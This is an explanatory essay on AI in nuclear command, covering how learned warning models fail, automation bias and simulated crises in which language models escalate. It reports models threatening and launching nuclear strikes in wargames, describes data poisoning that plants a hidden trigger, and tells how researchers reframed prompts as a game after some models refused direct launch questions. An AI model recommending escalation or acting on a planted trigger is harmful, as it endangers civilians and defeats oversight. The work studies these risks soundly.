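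AI could enter nuclear command systems without a deliberate decision to put it there. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and forces across all the services, relies on AI to interpret incoming data. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. A program bought to interpret data for conventional battles could therefore end up interpreting data for nuclear commanders too.

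So far, nuclear uses of AI do not seem to be a priority. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that they were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Pentagon had recently used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. The only nuclear progress they named was in the cybersecurity of the command network. Their judgement fits the public evidence better than Mishra and Reiner's claim of momentum, which rests largely on what officials say they will do. However, the public evidence may leave out secret programs that would change this assessment.

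### Russia and China

There is almost no public evidence about AI in Russia's nuclear command. Unconfirmed claims about Perimeter's software do not establish that it uses machine learning, and Russia's motives for automating retaliation do not show what it has built. Hays expects both Russia and China to put increasingly sophisticated AI into their systems.

Most claims about China are also inference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, including two academic experts on China. Working from little public information, participants thought China was moving toward "intelligent" warfare under a more centralised command. They suggested that it might use AI to track the American sensors looking for its mobile missiles, to help hide the missiles. They also thought that, because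 Xi Jinping has concentrated power in himself, China would rely on a machine's judgement only if he was willing to trust it.

Workshop participants heard that China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI. Either could speed up its own work in response to a program that does not exist. In a crisis, a government that wrongly believes its rival has connected warning sensors to an automatic launch system might also mistake a technical fault for the start of an attack.

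### How learned models fail

A machine-learning warning model has almost no examples of the attacks it is meant to detect. Suppose its training data contain ten million harmless events and 100 simulated attacks. A program that always reported "no attack" would be 99.999% accurate on these data but would miss every attack. Engineers can correct for this by giving missed attacks more weight in training, but they have to choose how much, and their choice affects how readily the model raises an alarm.

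The same shortage limits testing. If a model detects all of 300 independent attacks, engineers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind. If the test attacks are simulated, the result applies only to attacks that resemble the simulation, and an enemy would have good reason to plan one that does not.

Real inputs can also fall outside the training data. Many classifiers turn a raw score *z* for each category into a probability with the formula

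$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model can classify a signal only as a missile or sunlight, and it scores a new kind of research rocket 6 for missile and 2.5 for sunlight. The formula converts these scores into a 97% probability of a missile. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the model cannot answer "neither" unless its designers provide that option. An officer could easily mistake the 97% for the probability of an attack, although the calculation does not account for who launched the rocket or why. Engineers can add an "unknown" category and train the model to use it, but they cannot collect examples of everything unfamiliar.

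An enemy can exploit such errors. Suppose a simple model adds up 10,000 image points, each with a weight of 0.01 for or against "missile". Changing every point by 0.05 in the direction that favours "sunlight" moves the total by 5 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05). This exceeds the gap of 3.5 between the two scores above, so the answer flips, although a person might not see any difference in the image. Fooling a satellite this way is much harder than altering a computer file, because the attacker has to change what reaches the sensor or break into the network, and usually needs to know something about the model. An attacker can avoid part of this difficulty through data poisoning, which involves planting false examples in the training data years earlier so that the finished model behaves normally until a chosen signal appears.

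Nobody can list all the inputs that would mislead a large learned model. Conventional sensors can also be fooled, by decoys or jamming, but engineers can list the conditions that trigger a fixed rule and look for ways to fake them.

Language models add another kind of error. They learn to produce likely sequences of words, and a likely sentence can be false. A model summarising an alert might write that radar had confirmed the satellite report when the radar had detected nothing, because warning reports often contain that sentence. The Federation of American Scientists memo calls such errors confabulations and recommends that evaluators measure how prone a model is to them, using data relevant to its intended use. It also proposes separate tests of whether operators defer too much to a program when tired, distracted or under pressure. Public reports do not show whether any nuclear command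 system uses a language model.

All of these errors are harder to repair because large models are opaque. In 1980, engineers traced false missile counts to one chip and changed the message format that had let it cause an alarm. If a learned model had raised the alarm, they could probably have reproduced the error by feeding it the same data, but they might have found no single cause. Retraining could have corrected that case and left similar ones untouched. Mishra and Reiner write that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify, and recommend deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, for nuclear command. But a deterministic learned model can still be opaque, so determinism alone is not enough to let planners follow and verify its reasoning.

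### VRYAN

In the late 1970s, the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, developed a computer model to measure how close the country was to danger. The model was known as VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The fullest American account of it is a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The model used about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data to score Soviet power on a scale where American power was 100. Soviet officials considered 60 the minimum for safety and 40 dangerously inferior. By 1984, the Soviet score was 45.

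The program did not use modern machine learning. Specialists chose its weights, and they worked for leaders who already feared an American first strike. That fear shaped what they counted and how heavily they weighted it, so the resulting score looked like a measurement but rested on a political assumption. A declining score could show that the Soviet economy was falling behind, which was true, but not that the United States planned to attack.

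The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of preparation, such as lights on late at night in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that Moscow had asked for alarming reports, so officers sent them without believing them. Moscow then treated the reports as grounds for further concern and asked for more of them.

Such selection can make alarming signs seem more common than they are. Suppose officers make 1,000 observations, of which 20, or 2%, are alarming. If they report all 20 but only one in 20 of the reassuring ones, headquarters receives 69 reports, of which 29% are alarming. A faster computer would produce the wrong answer sooner but not correct it. A modern model trained on those reports would learn the same distortion, and its opacity would make the distortion harder to notice.

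It is unclear how much the field reports affected the computer's score, or how much the score affected Soviet leaders. The leaders did not attack, and may have treated the score as one report among many. VRYAN is therefore stronger evidence that people's fears can influence a model than that a model nearly caused a war.

### Integrate now or wait

Supporters of integration argue that better analysis would make warnings clearer. Hays suggests that a clearer warning could give more officials time to confer before the president decides. AI could also find intrusions that human staff would miss. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought it might offset human biases by presenting a more balanced analysis.

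Many workshop participants favoured moving slowly. The participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging a proposed use of AI in nuclear command. They also thought that much of the network was too old to run modern AI, and that this gave the government time to write rules before contractors built systems around the technology. Most importantly, they wanted officials to compare each proposal with ways of getting the same benefit without AI.

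Riding out an attack would give leaders far more time to decide than faster software could. They may have good reasons to reject that policy, but they cannot justify AI as the only way to gain time. The workshop also warned that faster analysis could push leaders to decide sooner.

The Hays paper, which the same organisation published in January 2026, argues less strongly for delay. It accepts AI for routine monitoring, maintenance and training, puts information triage and targeting help in a middle category, and treats opaque threat assessment under time pressure as high-risk. Hays wants designers to put resilience before speed, so that one failed component does not cause the rest to fail. The Federation's risk-framework memo proposes adding DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves trade-offs in nuclear modernisation, because the Council's members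 lack expertise in AI.

Waiting also carries risks, because an enemy could use AI to find weaknesses in the command network while the United States is still writing its guidance. The case for delay is therefore weakest for network defence. It is also weak for maintenance, where people can check the results and errors are seldom urgent. It is strongest for attack assessment and advice, because the data are poorest there and officials have the least time to notice a mistake.

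### Shaping a decision from upstream

A person can make the final decision and still depend on choices that software made earlier. AI systems increasingly determine which data matter and how options reach commanders, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the Pentagon's National Defense University.

Summary software can change a launch decision by omitting one piece of evidence, even when the president makes the decision personally. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, one sensor's alarm meant a 91% chance of a real attack, but only 9% if a working second sensor detected nothing. Suppose a summary program treats the second sensor's negative result as missing data and leaves it out. A president whose threshold for firing is 66% would fire after reading the summary but would wait if shown the full evidence.

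The design of a menu can have a similar effect. Suppose a planning program generates 40 responses to an attack, ranks them by expected damage to enemy forces, and displays the top three. Waiting for damage reports or calling the enemy's leader scores zero, so neither appears. The president may still think of them, but in a five-minute briefing is much more likely to choose a displayed option. This can happen even when the program correctly applies the ranking rule someone chose for it.

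Human staff also select and summarise, often with biases, but advisers can ask a colonel what the briefing left out, and different staffs may disagree. Staffs that all use the same program will tend to leave out the same things.

Hays recommends screens that show the trade-offs between options and leave room for diplomatic and other non-military responses. He also proposes letting cleared specialists flag and revise a program's outputs, with a record of every version. Nobody would have time to read that record during an attack, so the specialists would have to examine the ranking rules with the president's advisers in peacetime and test which options and contrary evidence the rules filter out before the briefing begins.

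## How people decide under threat and on a machine's advice

A person who is frightened, exhausted or already convinced that the enemy has chosen war can make a bad decision even after a complete briefing. The case for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons therefore depends on how well leaders decide whether to strike and how well operators judge whether to trust what their screens show.

### Leaders under pressure

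*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on how leaders misread each other. Jervis argued that leaders see a rival's actions as more centralised and coordinated than they are. Leaders also know their own government is divided and assume the rival knows it too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by accident, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Either government could easily have taken the other's mistake for a deliberate decision.

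People at the top of a hierarchy also tend to overestimate how much they control. The American fighters that took off to meet the stray U-2 carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures called for them. Leaders also rely more on fast, intuitive judgement when they are under stress and short of time. This can serve them well in familiar situations, but no leader has experience of a nuclear attack. Jervis thought leaders "can never be absolutely sure" how they would react to one.

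People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. This loss aversion makes leaders take greater risks to keep something than to acquire it, so a dispute is more dangerous when both sides believe they are defending what they already have. People also tend to gamble when every option looks like a loss. Whether this encourages a first strike depends on whether leaders see striking or waiting as the gamble.

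Suppose that how bad a loss feels is given by its square root (an invented rule). In an earlier example, striking first meant a certain loss of 30, and waiting meant a loss of 100 if the rival attacked. A leader who minimises average losses strikes once the chance of attack, *p*, passes 30%. A leader guided by felt losses compares √30, or about 5.5, with *p* × √100, or *p* × 10, and strikes only once *p* passes about 55%. This leader accepts a higher chance of attack because waiting is the gamble in this example, and the square-root rule favours a gamble over a certain loss of the same average size.

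Suppose the leader thinks waiting means a certain loss of 50, perhaps because the regime would fall, while striking offers an even chance of losing nothing or losing 110. Striking is worse on average, with an expected loss of 55, but it feels better, with a felt loss of 5.2 against 7.1 for waiting. Japan's leaders reasoned somewhat like this before Pearl Harbor. They knew the attack was a huge risk but thought it was their best chance of survival.

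### Why brinkmanship still ends in a choice

Schelling's brinkmanship relies on the risk that war starts through some process neither leader controls. Pauly and McDermott object that even if a nuclear weapon goes off by mistake, there is no nuclear war until someone decides to fire back.

Schelling pictured two climbers chained together on a slope that gets steeper toward a cliff. Pauly and McDermott prefer a cliff with ledges, where a climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and can still choose to climb back or jump. The risk comes from accidents, from leaders who lose control of themselves, and from people whom leaders cannot control.

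Pauly and McDermott use this to answer the problem of the victim's last move. The attacker can't know whether it will face a calculating leader or an angry one. Diplomats have used this uncertainty. In 1973 the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger that Moscow was so angry that it wanted to send troops to the Middle East. In 1991 Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister that Americans would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons.

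A loss of control is harder to fake. In 1969 President Nixon sent 18 nuclear-armed B-52s toward Soviet airspace, hoping to seem capable of anything. A North Vietnamese diplomat later said his government had not been fooled, because American troops were already withdrawing from Vietnam. Even a convincing act could have failed, because there is little point in giving in to someone who might attack anyway.

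Pauly and McDermott illustrate their theory with historical cases, which are not enough to estimate how likely an angry leader is to fire. But if rivals already believe that chance is 20%, automating the launch would further deter only a rival that expected to lose a great deal by waiting.

### Taboo and revenge

Many scholars believe that a nuclear taboo, a moral prohibition on using the weapons, also restrains leaders. Survey experiments suggest the taboo is weak among the American public. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was just as likely to work. The share rose to about two-fifths when the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one 70%, and to about half when the conventional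 strike's chance fell to 45%.

In Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), survey respondents read about a hypothetical war that began with an Iranian attack on an American aircraft carrier. The United States could launch an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Nearly 60% approved of the bombing if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about the same share approved if it would kill two million. Psychologists call this insensitivity to the number of victims *psychic numbing*. People with punitive attitudes also tend to be more supportive of nuclear use, which suggests that the wish for revenge plays a part.

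If leaders resembled these respondents, an attacker would be foolish to count on their restraint. But the respondents were not at risk themselves, and Iran had no nuclear weapons in the scenario, so they never had to weigh a nuclear reply. Officials and military officers also seem less willing than the public to use nuclear weapons. Public support can make officials more willing, but it affects their views on retaliation less than their views on first use against a state without nuclear weapons. The experiments make it plausible that a leader would retaliate, but they don't show how likely that is.

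### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Operators usually face the narrower question of whether to believe a program. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgement should count against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alarm sounded. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a program's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

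During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy jet, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) lists among the causes errors in the system that tracked aircraft and identified them as friend or foe, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Human operators were in the loop, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out, but they did not stop the system's error from leading to a shooting.

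In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Both crews needed a way to tell when the machine was wrong, because a rule to be more sceptical of machines might have helped in 2003 but done harm in 1988.

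Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use such advice with 9,016 adults in nine countries, though in China and Russia they surveyed only city residents. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI program or a human analyst, whether they called it well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

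People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it, while those who know more are aware of its limits.

The differences are modest, and few participants had much expertise, since only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to trust their own answers. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

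### Cadets and better machines

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the program's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

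The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public. Paying attention to testing is useful only if the tests are informative, and nobody can test a nuclear warning program on real attacks.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but the number of trials suggests that this figure includes cases in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, so such cases could account for most of the apparent rejections. The result is therefore weak evidence that future officers distrust good advice.

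It is more encouraging that the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public, but the comparison does not prove that training was the cause, since the public took the test in 2022, before AI chatbots became common, and the cadets took it three years later. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. And cadets are not warning officers, who may spend years watching a system that almost never signals an attack.

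That experience could make officers less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate program than with one whose accuracy varies. In an invented example, a program errs 10% of the time and its operator catches half the errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 5% of cases. A better program errs 1% of the time, but its operator has come to trust it and catches only one error in ten, which leaves uncaught errors in 0.9% of cases. The program's error rate is ten times lower, but the rate of uncaught errors is only about five and a half times lower, because the operator now adds very little.

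### Does human error save us?

The political scientist Nathan Orlando defends unpredictable human operators in *Salvific User Error* (*Survival*, 2026). According to the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, he argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which involve people. He thinks doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects in a decision-maker. His main examples are the moonrise alarm of 1960 and Petrov's refusal to report an attack in 1983. In his view, people prevented disaster by departing from procedure, which a system that followed its instructions perfectly would not have done.

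Petrov's case is the best evidence here for the value of disobedience. Chatham House writes that he received an official reprimand for not following protocol. The officers who dismissed the American alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980, however, were doing their job when they checked the warnings. Their cases support giving people a chance to check, but are weaker evidence for disobedience.

The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because all of them were false alarms and restraint was always right. An officer who disbelieved every warning, including real ones, would have been right every time. Nobody has had to recognise a real nuclear attack from a warning display, so these cases cannot show how well people distinguish real attacks from false alarms. They are weak evidence even of restraint, because if people wrongly accepted 45% of such alarms, there would still be about a 5% chance of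 five correct dismissals in a row.

Human judgement has also led people to fire when they should have held back. The Soviet officers who shot down a U-2 over Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis acted without permission. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020. None of these mistakes involved nuclear weapons, but they happened under the kind of tension in which a nuclear warning would arrive. Petrov's colleagues might have reacted differently to the same warning, and it was partly luck that he was on duty that night.

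Orlando concludes that AI can help with intelligence and data analysis but should not decide whether to launch. He concedes that no state could be certain its rivals were respecting a ban, and that an attacker who suspects automatic retaliation would be less likely to strike. He compares this to Nixon's madman strategy, with an AI as the madman, though a successful bluff would have the same effect.

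### The calmer machine

A program does not panic, want revenge or fear for its family. *AI In The Line Of Fire* acknowledges that AI's rapid analysis could in theory prevent rash human errors, but raises ethical concerns about using AI for such decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that AI's effect on stability may change as people learn about the systems and gain experience with them. A program that always waited for radar confirmation would have rejected Petrov's alarm, as he did, no matter who was on duty.

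The same consistency makes the program's mistakes harder to contain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program accepts 2% of false alarms as real, while each of three officers in a chain accepts 20%. If the officers judge independently, all three accept a false alarm only 0.8% of the time. Three copies of the program still accept 2%, because they all make the same mistakes. The officers lose this advantage if they all defer to the same display or to whoever speaks first.

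Calmness is also more useful for judging a warning than for deterring an attack. After a first strike, a calculating leader would not retaliate, and neither would a program that compared outcomes, unless its designers had built it to ignore the comparison.

A state could get some of the benefit by using software only to block launches. For example, a program might block a launch recommendation that relied on one sensor, while only people could order a strike. The program could restrain a panicking officer without being able to start a war. But it could also wrongly block retaliation after a real attack. Someone would therefore need the authority to override it, and a panicking leader might use that authority.

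### When approval is real

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that launch decisions should remain the sole domain of human leaders. But a leader with that authority may still add nothing to a program's recommendation. Members of an NTI advisory group (2025) were concerned that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". How much a person's approval adds depends on how much more likely they are to approve a correct recommendation than a false one.

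Suppose half of a program's warnings of attack are real. The table shows how likely a warning is to be real once an officer has approved it. All the numbers are invented.

| Officer's situation | Approves real warnings | Approves false warnings | Chance an approved warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has time and separate sensor data | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Sees only the program's summary | 95% | 80% | 54% |
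| Has seconds and approves everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All four officers are in the loop, but only the first makes much difference. The officer needs time to find and compare evidence before answering. The evidence also has to be independent, because an officer who sees only the program's summary can catch contradictions in it but not errors in the data behind it.

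The officer must also be free to refuse. An officer who expects punishment for rejecting a real warning, but none for passing on a false one, has good reason to approve when in doubt. Petrov's colleagues would have learned this from his reprimand. Commanders could reward well-founded refusals and insert false recommendations into exercises without telling the officers. The exercises would also need realistic attacks, or officers would learn to reject everything.

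The demand that a valid order always be carried out conflicts with the freedom to refuse. If every missile crew could question whether an attack was real, an enemy might hope that many would hesitate. Crews also have little information to judge by. The freedom is more useful among the officers who assess the warning and the advisers who brief the president. They can still see the separate sensor data, and their refusal can stop a mistaken launch before any order exists.

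## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Officers can better judge when to refuse a program's advice if someone has tested what it tends to recommend. Researchers have mostly tested language models by putting them in charge of countries in simulated crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. In the first, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations. Most models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the second, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted with the scenario. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies.

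### A tournament of 21 crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in a crisis. One state had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. The two were loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

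Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game.

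Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear step, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would push the model's action one to three rungs higher. Only that model received the information that the escalation was accidental.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
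| Threatened to destroy cities, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Chose an all-out nuclear strike | Never | Once | Never |
| Reached an all-out strike by accident | Never | Never | Twice |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond the mildest nuclear signal. The term "tactical use" is slightly misleading because Payne also counted everything above a limited nuclear strike on his ladder, including two rungs that only threaten to destroy cities. A model that made such a threat without firing anything would still be counted.

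Gemini chose its all-out strike on the fourth turn of a scenario whose instructions included the warning that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". GPT-5.2 never chose one, contrary to some of the paper's footnotes. In two games, the accident rule escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to an all-out strike. In one, it had chosen a final warning, one rung below the top. In the other, it had chosen a set of tactical strikes, three rungs below the top, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

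A final warning is more dangerous than it looks, because any accident at that level of escalation leads to all-out war. If the risk of an accident is 10% per turn, a model that issues a final warning three turns in a row has a 27% chance of causing the war it was trying to avoid. Schelling called this kind of risk a "threat that leaves something to chance", and a model that always stops one step short of all-out war offers little protection against it.

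Opponents also de-escalated after only 25% of the nuclear moves and 27% of the explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but at higher levels it went further than announced 60% to 70% of the time.

### Deadlines and unused concessions

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had often come to expect restraint, and Gemini twice dismissed its nuclear warnings as bluffs. On the last turn of a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons and won, after writing that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

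Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. If the deadline had no effect and the games were otherwise alike, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. However, the scenarios also differed in other ways. In one deadline scenario, the leader was told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" to save the regime. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

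The deadline probably had some effect of its own. The clearest evidence is the mineral contest, where the instructions did not mention nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 still crossed the nuclear threshold both times it played. Payne also reports, without figures, that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced.

It is less clear that the effect would carry over to a real crisis. In a game that ends on turn 15, nobody can retaliate for a strike made on that turn. Since the score counts territory, a losing player has good reason to strike then. Real leaders face deadlines too, but an adversary can still retaliate after the deadline passes.

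Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. Payne calls this result "somewhat alarming". The most accommodating option the models chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may make capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

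The game's design may explain more simply why the models didn't concede. A player who concedes loses territory to any opponent who acts more forcefully. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so the two can't trade concessions that leave both better off. Players in the alliance scenario read that backing down would set off a cascade of defections, and players in other scenarios read that it would lead to global decline or the end of the regime. Human players might not have conceded under these conditions either.

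### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested models on short scenarios instead of a game with a winner. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, other states' weapons programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team expanded these into 9,514 prompts by substituting different real countries and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

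In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options, listed in random order. In one, China had destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, and Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear |
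|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

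Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their escalation answers, and nearly all of these choices were threats. A program picking at random would choose one of the two nuclear options 40% of the time.

All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% some of a model's runs recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one. If DeepSeek had picked a nuclear option at random in 20% of its answers, about 67% of its prompts would have received both kinds of answer. The actual figure was 42%, so both the scenario and chance influenced its answers. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 51%, but the actual figure was 13%. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

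Suppose such a model, when asked for advice, recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An aide who asks once probably won't see that recommendation, but one who wants it can keep asking, with a 67% chance of getting it within five tries.

The share of nuclear options varied widely with the country the model advised. Averaged over the models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. GLM reached 55% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines, and some, such as Pakistan, threaten early use. But a staff that used one of these models to play North Korea in an exercise could come to expect nuclear threats for reasons nobody had checked.

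Wording that added pressure had less effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. DeepSeek then chose nuclear options about eight percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about four points more often each. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. When the added sentences raised a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek chose nuclear options significantly more often than it did without any added sentences.

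Restraint in a crisis also did not predict cooperation on arms control. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model but declined to cooperate 69% of the time. Claude never recommended nuclear use, yet it declined 54% of the time.

### Why the rates differ so much

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so their results can be compared on the same model. GPT-5.2 crossed Payne's tactical threshold in 64% of games, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 benchmark answers.

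Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. GPT-5.2 made about 280 decisions, roughly 20 per game. Payne's tables imply that between 3% and 8% of these decisions were at or above the threshold. A 5% chance per decision gives a 64% chance of crossing the threshold at least once over 20 turns (1 − 0.95²⁰). Six of the 30 options were at or above the threshold, so a player choosing at random would have crossed it in almost every game of that length.

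But 5% is hundreds of times higher than 0.01%. Counting threats against cities as nuclear use explains some of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from differences in design. Payne's models played leaders, faced an opponent who was also escalating, and gained territory by escalating further, whereas the benchmark's models advised on a single decision and had nothing to win.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave the model stronger incentives to launch. The model advises the only nuclear-armed side in a contest over a fictional resource. Its instructions say that the leadership expects to win, that launching wins immediately, and that there can be no retaliation, but they do not mention civilians. The model makes one decision after nine scripted rounds. Touchent ran each version 30 times.

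GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when its side was already winning comfortably. Across the three studies, the same model chose nuclear use almost never, in about one decision in 20, or every time. The researchers may have used different settings, but that would not make any one of these figures GPT-5.2's general rate of nuclear use.

Touchent also tested newer model versions than Payne did, with mixed results. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of English runs when its side was losing, but never when it was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97% of runs when losing, 93% when level and 40% when ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every run when losing or level and in 53% when ahead, although it recommended nuclear use in only 1.9% of benchmark answers.

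The language of the prompt changed how often some models launched. When its side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English, the launch rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to write the analysis in Japanese instead, it was 37%. Neither instruction mentioned strategy. Language had no such effect on five of the nine models, four of which launched almost every time in either language.

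### What a simulated crisis can show

Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. This framing made the experiment possible but limits what can be inferred from the launches. A model that picks the winning move after being told to win may only be following instructions, just as wiping out an opponent in a board game doesn't show that a player is willing to kill. The result is more worrying if a military user would also present a real decision as a problem of winning, which is plausible.

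Payne answers a similar criticism, that the Cold War setting led the models to behave as they did. He points out that all three received the same descriptions of the two states, yet behaved very differently whichever side they played. This is a fair argument that the setting did not cause the differences between models. It does not address the overall level of nuclear use, which could have been raised by the reward for escalating that all three faced.

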